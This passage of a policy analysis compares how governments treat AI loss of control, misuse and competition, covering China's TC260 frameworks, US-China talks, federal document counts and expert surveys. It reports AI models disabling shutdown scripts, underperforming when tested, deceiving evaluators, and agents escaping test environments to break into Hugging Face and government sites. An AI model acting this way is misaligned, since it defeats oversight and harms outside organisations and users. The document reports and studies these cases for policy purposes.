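The second version of the Chinese framework, from September 2025, made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. It also warned of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Its countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The American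 state laws on frontier AI require no such off-switch, but unlike the Chinese framework, they are binding.

The third version of TC260's framework, from September 2026, treats loss of control as a current problem as well as a predicted one. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moves much of the subject into its first category, the safety of models themselves. It describes models that take permissions nobody gave them, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It also cites industry reports that some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately underperformed once they detected a test, or broke out of test environments into real systems. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people may become unable to predict or control its speed and direction.

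The passages on deception and shutdown are about misalignment. But the phrase "loss of control" doesn't reliably show how much of a Chinese text is about misalignment. In the first version, it also covers failures caused by careless use or outside attacks. In the second, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons refers to the risk that terrorists might learn how to make them, which is misuse.

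The framework also addresses competition. Its first and third versions both list foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, and the third version calls innovation the first priority.

### Binding rules and guidance

None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes the third as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products.

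| Text | Legal force | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Not mentioned |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Guidance | Last of 26 risks |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Diplomatic proposal | Only "controllability" |
| Labelling measures, September 2025 | Binding | Not mentioned |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance | A governance principle |
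| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Named as a security risk |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Specific behaviours described |

China has written binding rules for the AI risks it prioritizes, and Sheehan and Singer consider control over politically sensitive content the main force behind them. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Separate measures have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

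The regulator can also work quickly. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it, and labelling standards were in force within nine months. Two years after TC260 first described the danger of deception and self-copying, no comparable duty to test for them has followed. Part of the reason may be that it is much easier to check whether a video has a label than whether a model would evade its operators.

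The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to a practical rule. In them, the CAC and other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws. The Straits Times also reports that a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, which could turn some of this guidance into duties.

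In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

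The same issue reports that China's white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other AI-assisted weapons risks and hacking. So Chinese official texts don't always put misuse first either.

### What the leadership has said

The scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned of losing control through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. His warning doesn't show what he told the Politburo, but the Party's leaders had at least chosen an adviser who takes the risk seriously. On the sidelines of the conference, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines.

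China's diplomatic text from the same conference, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), was much milder. Most of its 13 points are about infrastructure, data, adoption and help for developing countries. The one point on AI safety calls for risk assessments, testing and emergency response, and mentions "misuse and abuse" but not AI systems escaping their operators. The word "controllability" appears twice, without a definition.

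Xi was more direct at the following year's conference, in July 2026, where he made the remark about AI always remaining under human control. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This describes misalignment. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article may express only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slower development.

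"Human control" can also have a political meaning. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. The Chinese government already supervises what chatbots can write, so it has reasons to dislike a model that ignores instructions, whether or not it worries about human extinction.

### Adoption, exports and a new organisation

China wants AI throughout its economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which aims for new devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Agents are also the systems that TC260 now worries about most. Sheehan and Singer judged that autumn that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

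China's main diplomatic project on AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later, with Shanghai as the tentative headquarters. Tanner and colleagues note that Chinese officials presented it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. An accompanying plan from the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments covers data, computing power, open-source development and applications, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). One of the plan's eight areas is security governance.

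The organisation might still become important for safety. TC260 wants to use it to work towards a global governance framework. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expects it to replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. The association was launched around the Paris summit as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. If the organisation takes over that role, the work will be led by a body whose founders mostly joined for other reasons.

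In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of these technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

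The controls would do little about loss of control. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, which suits Chinese companies that compete by letting anyone download their models. Once a company releases a model this way, nobody can recall every copy. This matters in practice because in August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AISI.

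### The record with the United States

Before 2026, the two countries had agreed on very little. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that their official dialogue on AI last met in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their published accounts of the meeting. It was a political understanding with no means of verification.

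When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a new dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), describes a regular exchange on "risks and benefits", with the next one due by November. It also says both countries agreed to use Trump's term "Super Intelligence".

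The Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, that China's one-page statement gave little detail. China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The Associated Press reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel, so the evidence for it is better than the evidence for what American officials described two months later.

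Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese electricity network. The US could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which might prevent retaliation. But if "incident" covered only attacks by people, the two governments might not use the channel for a case like this, where it would help most with loss of control.

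The White House has ruled out anything more ambitious. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi still disagreed widely when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again asked for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but he didn't explain what these would be. Such an agreement doesn't necessarily contradict his rejection of global rules, because two governments can agree on limits without creating an international regulator.

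Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. For now, the evidence for the agreement is an American official's account of a conversation, which is weaker evidence than the nuclear understanding of 2024.

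Competition continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, had written in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

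### Control of weapons and control of models

Keeping humans in control of weapons and controlling misaligned AI are separate problems. A drone that selects its own targets lacks human control in the military sense, but it isn't misaligned if it does what its developers intended. An officer might also approve every strike but rely on a misaligned model to sort the intelligence, and would then be deciding with information the model had distorted.

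A rule that a person must approve each attack would therefore help prevent accidents and hasty escalation, but it wouldn't require anyone to test whether a model deceives its users. It also wouldn't stop a model from copying itself out of a company's data centre, which may involve no weapon or military decision.

Xi's phrase about human control could refer to automated war or misalignment, which makes it easy for other leaders to agree with. Bessent's comments were plainly about military operations. The agreements of 2024 and 2026 are good news for people worried about automated war, but only weak evidence that the two governments are cooperating on misalignment. The incident channel could become stronger evidence, depending on which incidents the governments decide to report.

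### Real concern or cheap diplomacy?

One reading of China's language on loss of control is that its scientists and some of its leaders are worried about it. Sheehan and Singer think the second framework was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, and ten days later invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. The wording of the documents also supports their view. If China had written about loss of control mainly to impress foreigners, the strongest wording should have been in its diplomats' text, the Action Plan of 2025, but it was in the standards committee's text.

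The other reading is that China gives up little by taking this position. It can present itself as the responsible power while Trump rejects global rules, and it can expect never to have to accept the rules it asks for. TC260 published official English translations of its frameworks, and a Chinese scholar quoted by China Daily said the second framework offered a "China solution" to global AI governance. At Seoul in 2024, China had the chance to endorse more precise language on models that evade oversight, but it didn't sign. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

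Both readings are probably right about different people. A researcher on a standards committee can be sincerely worried about deceptive models while a diplomat uses the same sentence to embarrass Washington. The domestic texts make it hard to believe the concern is only for show, but the lack of binding duties suggests it hasn't yet outweighed the wish for rapid adoption.

More statements from China won't show whether its concern is real, because it could make them either way. The best evidence would be a decision that burdens its own developers, such as delaying a leading Chinese model because it had evaded its testers, or making developers file the results of tests for deception as they already file their algorithms. Recursive self-improvement would be a good test. TC260 has urged vigilance about it, while Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training",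 according to jacquesthibs. If the CAC allows this without conditions, the warning in its framework will look much less serious.

China's use of the incident channel would also help show how seriously it takes loss of control, especially if it reported an escape by a Chinese company's agent that the US hadn't already discovered. If its concern were only a diplomatic position, it would have no reason to volunteer something so embarrassing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could start by defining what counts as an incident.

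## What do counts of documents, money and staff show?

US federal documents on AI mention misuse much more often than misalignment. Of the 684 documents that Hung and colleagues studied, 160 mention fraud and 38 mention misalignment. Published figures on money and staff rarely separate misuse from misalignment, and none of these numbers shows whether attention to misalignment has grown.

### Misalignment in 684 federal documents

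Hung and colleagues used documents from AGORA whose last major activity, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They used ratings that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that maps AI risks and the rules meant to address them. For each of 24 risks, the model classified each document as omitting the risk, mentioning it in a few sentences at most, or covering it in detail, usually by setting out measures in at least a paragraph.

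The study's category for misalignment is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It includes systems that exploit flaws in how developers reward them, and systems that deceive people or seek power.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detail | Mentions per mention of misalignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misalignment | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 1.0 |
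| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 2.9 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 3.2 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 3.4 |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 4.2 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 6.6 |

Misalignment has exactly as many mentions as toxic content and environmental harm. Nearly half of the documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems, the most frequently mentioned risk. Only nine mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another, and only one of the nine goes into detail.

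About three times as many documents mention misuse (cyberattacks and weapons) as mention misalignment, and nearly five times as many deal with it in detail (48 against 10). Racing appears in 6.6 times as many documents as misalignment, but only 4.1 times as many deal with it in detail, because most documents that mention racing propose nothing specific to reduce it.

### Overlaps and a possible mix-up

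A document can count towards several risks, so the six figures for mentions can't be summed to give a number of documents. They add up to 814, which is more than the number of documents in the study.

The total number of documents that mention misuse must still be between 160 and 402. It would be 160 if every document on cyberattacks or disinformation also mentioned fraud, and 402 if no document mentioned more than one of the three. So between 4.2 and 10.6 times as many documents mention misuse as mention misalignment. For documents that discuss these risks in detail, the range is 6.2 to 16 times.

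That range leaves out dangerous capabilities, a category that mixes misuse, misalignment and accidents. If all 123 documents in that category were about misaligned systems, and none was already among the 38, misalignment would have 161 documents, about as many as fraud. This is very unlikely, but it shows how much the count depends on how researchers define one category.

The counts for fraud and weapons may also be swapped. In the study's appendix, the description under fraud covers malware and weapons, and the one under weapons covers scams and blackmail. The MIT list of risks numbers weapons 4.2 and fraud 4.3, and Hung and colleagues reverse these numbers. This may only be a labelling error, but if the model used the original numbering, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons, and 112 mention fraud. A swap could explain why only 20% of the documents counted under fraud mention finance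 or insurance. Either way, about three to four times as many documents mention each of these risks as mention misalignment, and the range for misuse as a whole stays the same.

"Competitive dynamics" means the risk that developers or governments in a race will release unsafe systems. A document that merely urges the US to beat China shouldn't qualify, so the total of 251 documents doesn't measure support for competition.

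Some documents of that kind may have been counted anyway. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to overstate a document's coverage of a risk when the document contains language about governance. The Initiative's *AI Governance Map* also warned against relying on the result for another category, "governance failure", because the model hadn't interpreted it well enough. It would be surprising if more than a third of federal AI documents really treated racing as a danger, since the White House describes winning the race as its goal.

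### How far to trust the count

CSET describes a pilot that tested the method on only six documents, comparing five language models with six human reviewers. The team then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had not finished a systematic validation when it published its map. Errors matter most for rare categories. If the model had wrongly counted ten of the 38 documents as mentioning misalignment, the ratio of documents mentioning cyberattacks and weapons to those mentioning misalignment would rise from 2.9 to 4.

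The choice of documents also affects the result. AGORA mostly excludes laws that apply to AI without being about it. Older laws already ban fraud and hacking, but few deal with a system that deceives its own developer, so misuse probably has an even larger lead in American law as a whole than in the count. However, the study leaves out state laws, including the California and New York laws that define evasion of a developer's control as a possible catastrophe, and it ends before the incidents of summer 2026.

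The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws and provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Unlike the study by Hung and colleagues, it leaves out bills that never became law. Most of the 147 come from annual defence acts. The Observatory splits long laws into separate entries in AGORA, so one defence act can count as many "documents".

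The risks these enacted texts address most often are security, reliability and safety. "Safety" is a very broad category that includes military systems that must work without GPS and a review of defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. The Observatory does not list misalignment among the common risks. It also found that more of the texts support AI, for example by funding research or training, than address its risks or harms. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. The White House's AI Action Plan shows a similar pattern.

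A different selection of texts gives almost the opposite ranking. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 prominent texts, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and AI companies' own safety policies, on 29 risks. Scores ranged from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. Alignment and control had the highest average of eight groups of risks, at 1.04, while security and conflict averaged 0.73. The EU AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict.

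One person assigned these scores, and an average of 1.04 means little more than a mention. Franklin also chose texts partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and the company policies raised the alignment score. But the contrast with Hung and colleagues makes sense, because the best-known texts on frontier AI often discuss control, while most US government documents on AI concern other subjects, such as defence procurement or deepfakes.

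Some methods can't separate misalignment from other risks. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) rates AI policies by five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A law about deceptive models would fall under safety and security, together with laws on many unrelated hazards. The paper also points out that commercial language models' ratings of the same kind of text vary with the prompt and the model, which is another reason for caution about automated counts.

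### How experts rate the same risks

Whether 38 documents are too few depends partly on how serious misalignment is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

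For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that existing practices continue and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

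| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

The figure of about 17% for misalignment comes from adding back the eight points by which the experts thought pragmatic efforts would reduce it. The order of the rows may not mean much because the uncertainty is large. For cyberattacks and weapons, the 95% interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

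By the experts' estimates, a catastrophe from cyberattacks or weapons is about 1.2 times as likely as one from misalignment. Federal documents mention the cyberattack and weapons risk 2.9 times as often as misalignment and discuss it in detail 4.8 times as often. Misalignment therefore gets less written attention than its estimated danger would suggest. But written attention need not be proportional to danger. One good law might reduce a risk more than 50 mentions would, and some risks may be better handled through research than legislation.

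The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the figures for misalignment and weapons come from different groups. People who work on misalignment may take it more seriously than other specialists do.

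Answers to another question, which let every expert choose three top concerns from the full list, show some sign of this. The most common choice was cyberattacks and weapons, chosen by 26.8%, and misalignment was not among the top five. In written comments, some experts thought misalignment implausible with current types of AI. Others thought it unlikely, but rapidly catastrophic if it happened.

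In this study, a catastrophe from misalignment can also happen without a loss of control. Agents that pursued the wrong goals across thousands of companies could cause $100 billion in losses even if they were easy to switch off.

The experts gave high responsibility for almost every risk to both the developers of general-purpose AI and governments and other rule-makers. They therefore think governments can't reasonably leave misalignment to the developers.

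### No trend in these counts

Hung and colleagues give one total for each risk over slightly more than six years, so their 38 documents on misalignment could mean that interest rose steadily, peaked in 2023 or never changed. The Emerging Technology Observatory likewise describes its 147 enacted texts as a single group. The MIT project published results for more than 950 documents and later for more than 1,000, but the increase reflects additions to the archive as well as what governments were writing at the time.

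Counts of politicians have the same limitation. *What Washington Says About AGI*, from January 2026, used language models to search for and score the public statements of every member of Congress. It found that roughly 20 members, fewer than 4% of Congress, took artificial general intelligence seriously. Two of them, the Republican representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were concerned only about losing an AI race to China, so the figure is not a count of people worried about loss of control. An earlier survey by the same method would be needed to show whether the group had grown.

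The G7 Research Group's annual count of AI commitments comes closest to showing a trend, but it includes commitments of every kind, such as promises to help small businesses adopt AI.

Researchers could build a better series from AGORA, since its documents have dates, but they would need to calculate shares as well as totals. Suppose misalignment appeared in two of 50 federal documents in one year and in ten of 300 a few years later. The number of documents mentioning it would have risen fivefold, but the share would have fallen from 4% to 3.3%. That could still count as growing attention, depending on the question, because ten documents could have more effect than two even if they were a smaller part of the government's work on AI.

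The choice of date would matter too. Hung and colleagues found that one provision took 664 days to get from proposal to enactment. If researchers dated it by its last activity, they would record the concern behind it as arising nearly two years late.

### Money and staff

Budgets should be better evidence of a government's priorities than documents, because a government can mention many risks in one law but has to divide a limited budget among them. However, the figures available for the UK and the EU measure different things in different years.

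| Resource | Figure | Part for misalignment alone |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce that became AISI | £100 million, announced in 2023 | Unclear |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, first grants in February 2026 | All of it, but some is private money |
| EU AI Office | 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in the safety team | Unclear |
| EU fund for AI gigafactories | €20 billion, proposed in 2025 | None |

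Only the UK's Alignment Project can confidently be counted as addressing misalignment. Subtracting OpenAI's contribution leaves at most £21.4 million of public money, and subtracting the other private donations would lower that figure further.

The EU AI Office's safety team has 38 members and has to deal with every systemic risk. If they divided their time equally among the four risks that the Code of Practice requires its signatories to address, the equivalent of nine or ten people would work on loss of control. This is only an illustration, since the team has no reason to divide its time equally. Even if the whole team worked only on loss of control, 38 people would be checking how the world's leading AI companies handle it.

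A proper comparison would need annual budgets and staff numbers for AISI, CAISI and the AI Office in the same year. Even these would be of little use for measuring CAISI's work on misalignment. Given its stated mission, its accounts could show no spending on misalignment even if its evaluators regularly found models behaving in ways their developers didn't intend.

The EU's planned gigafactory fund is roughly 600 times as large as the Alignment Project, but this is weak evidence about priorities. Chips and data centres cost far more than researchers' salaries, so a government that put alignment first would probably still spend more on computing. Some of that computing could also support safety research. The way a safety institute divides its staff and machines between misalignment and misuse would be more informative, because using them for one leaves less for the other.

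## Why do misuse and competition get more attention than misalignment?

Competition gets the most attention because AI already brings money and military strength, and because governments fear that caution would leave them behind. Misuse gets more attention than misalignment because it resembles crimes and attacks that states already know how to fight, and because the evidence for it was stronger until the summer of 2026.

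### Familiar enemies and existing agencies

When a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital, there is a person to catch, a law against the act and an agency responsible for responding. At the Seoul summit, ministers could cite conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but had no similar agreements for models that evade oversight. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish misuse, which comes from outside an AI system, from loss of control, which arises within it. They also think risks with simple causes tend to look better supported by evidence than risks with complicated causes, even when the danger is comparable.

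Work on loss of control has largely survived where it is part of an agency's job, as one would expect if agencies matter this much. The UK's institute, which had loss of control in its remit from the start, kept working on it after ministers stopped mentioning it. The American agencies that test models have instructions about hacking and weapons, and mostly test for those.

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations treats misuse by dangerous people and misalignment, in which models "go rogue", as two sides of one problem. Goldstein argues that Washington neglects both because of competing debates over jobs, the trillions of dollars pledged to AI infrastructure and the power of technology billionaires. This explains well why Congress spends too little time on security, but not why it spends more of that time on misuse than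 on misalignment.

### Politics, profit and China

Kraus gives the fullest account of why democracies shifted their focus from AI's risks to its opportunities, and considers Donald Trump's return to office a major cause. The Biden administration had sponsored the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Trump distrusted such cooperation and threatened tariffs on countries whose rules hurt American technology companies, which gave other leaders reason to avoid a quarrel with him.

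Trump's party also disliked the word "safety". In April 2025, Republican senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship on race and gender. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guidance on AI risk. Kraus suspects that these associations made the administration wary of any discussion of AI risk, even when those subjects were only a small part of it.

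Much of the work continued under new names, but the Action Plan also dropped evasion of human control from the dangers that frontier tests should cover. Cruz's complaint about the word "safety" had nothing to do with that, so the partisan explanation accounts for the new names better than for the omission. It also can't explain why the plan kept misuse, since Biden's officials had treated both misuse and evasion of human control as matters of safety.

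Trump also cannot be the cause of what happened before his election in November 2024. Kraus points out that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, ChatGPT came out and the French company Mistral AI raised €105 million. One of Mistral's co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs and a founding member of President Macron's party. In 2023, he warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus thinks lobbying by much richer companies probably mattered too.

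Lobbying shouldn't lead governments to favour misuse over misalignment, because companies have to pay for tests and reports on either risk, though it is a good explanation for weak rules. California's legislators, for example, cut the maximum fine in SB 53 for every kind of catastrophe. xAI rejected most of the EU's Code of Practice but signed the chapter that covers loss of control.

Fear of China also predates Trump's second term. In autumn 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AI that surpasses the best human minds. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 set off record losses in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and a Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Smaller democracies also worried about their small share of the world's computing power. Kraus cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the US had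 about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. A government in that position may think slowing down is too risky.

Rivalry probably also favours misuse over misalignment. Misuse fits easily into a contest between states because an enemy can steal a model or use one to attack a power grid, whereas an escaped model would not be acting for any state. If rivalry were the main cause, though, countries outside the race should worry more about loss of control, and the evidence on this is mixed. Finland's president led the call for control of frontier models in September 2026. But in the UN's consultation that year, governments put capacity-building first, even though most of them have no frontier company to protect.

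The benefits of AI had also become easier to see. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. Ukraine said it had done $7 billion of damage to Russian military aircraft in one attack, using AI-assisted drones worth less than $250,000. Ministers can cite such figures in speeches, but nobody can count how many catastrophes alignment funding has prevented.

### How strong was the evidence?

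An explanation more flattering to governments is that they paid less attention to loss of control because the evidence for it was weaker. Uuk and colleagues tested how strong that evidence was. The first two authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so they had little reason to understate the danger.

The researchers searched until August 2025 and collected 19 studies on eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of them separately assessed whether each study's experiment measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each answer as reasonable, a cause for caution, or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

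A single "insufficient" mark made a finding speculative. Mostly cautionary marks made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the result, and mostly reasonable marks made it highly plausible or implausible. For example, one study found that models could copy themselves. It got one reasonable mark and two cautionary ones, so it counted as weakly plausible evidence. Another study, which found that current models lacked the skills to copy themselves, got the same marks. Together, the two studies left self-copying rated "speculative".

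Uuk and colleagues then worked out how a stricter or more lenient reader would have judged each property.

| Property | Findings for / against | Strict reader | Their judgement | Lenient reader |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
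| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers score a model) | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (as with the coin agent) | 1 / 0 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
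| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 3 / 3 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The most common weakness was realism, and no study was rated "reasonable" on whether its results would hold elsewhere. Many of the deception experiments gave the model a goal or strong hints, so they show that it can deceive people but not that it would do so unprompted. Uuk and colleagues also cite a warning that researchers may be reading human-like scheming into AI systems, much as some researchers in the 1970s read too much into apes' use of sign language.

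The review has two opposing biases. Its studies were chosen partly for their influence, which favours striking results, though even these earned only weak grades. But the models studied dated from mid-2025 at the latest, while the review came out in October 2026. Its judgement on situational awareness already looks doubtful, given the agent that identified AISI by name in a disguised test environment.

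Better evidence may also be impossible to get safely. The most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to let it try, which no responsible laboratory should do.

Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in testing, without dismissing the risk of misalignment or taking resources from dangers with stronger evidence. They want regulators to stop applying one standard of proof to every kind of risk. They prefer testing what models do to asking models about themselves, and they want more realistic test environments, incident reporting and independent evaluators. But they warn that incident reports can't be enough, because in the worst cases nobody might detect a loss of control in time or recover from it.

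The *International AI Safety Report* puts more weight on timing. Bengio and colleagues argue that preparing to manage a loss of control may take a long time and might have to start before the evidence is settled. This argument could justify preparing for any disaster somebody can imagine, but Uuk and colleagues offer a way to limit it by asking for some evidence before a government commits resources. Most of the properties they studied meet that low standard. The remaining disagreement is about what to pay for. Better tests are enough if governments will have time to act on the results. Otherwise, governments should already be funding alignment research and making sure that people can shut down the systems they depend on.

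### What happened when the evidence improved

In 2026, AI agents began to act against real organisations without anyone asking them to, which makes it possible to check whether governments give misalignment more attention when there is more evidence of it.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) later reported that thousands of agents had escaped and hundreds had joined the attack. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, and on 18 August it announced better security and monitoring. It also admitted to dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the US and Australia. In some cases agents had leaked ChatGPT users'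 private images.

The new controls failed after about a month. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. The damage was trivial compared with July's, but OpenAI stopped training again. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council that week.

Poor security was part of the problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses misalignment that arose in training and evaluation.

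Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Such behaviour is less alarming when a model believes it is in a simulation than when it knows it isn't. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

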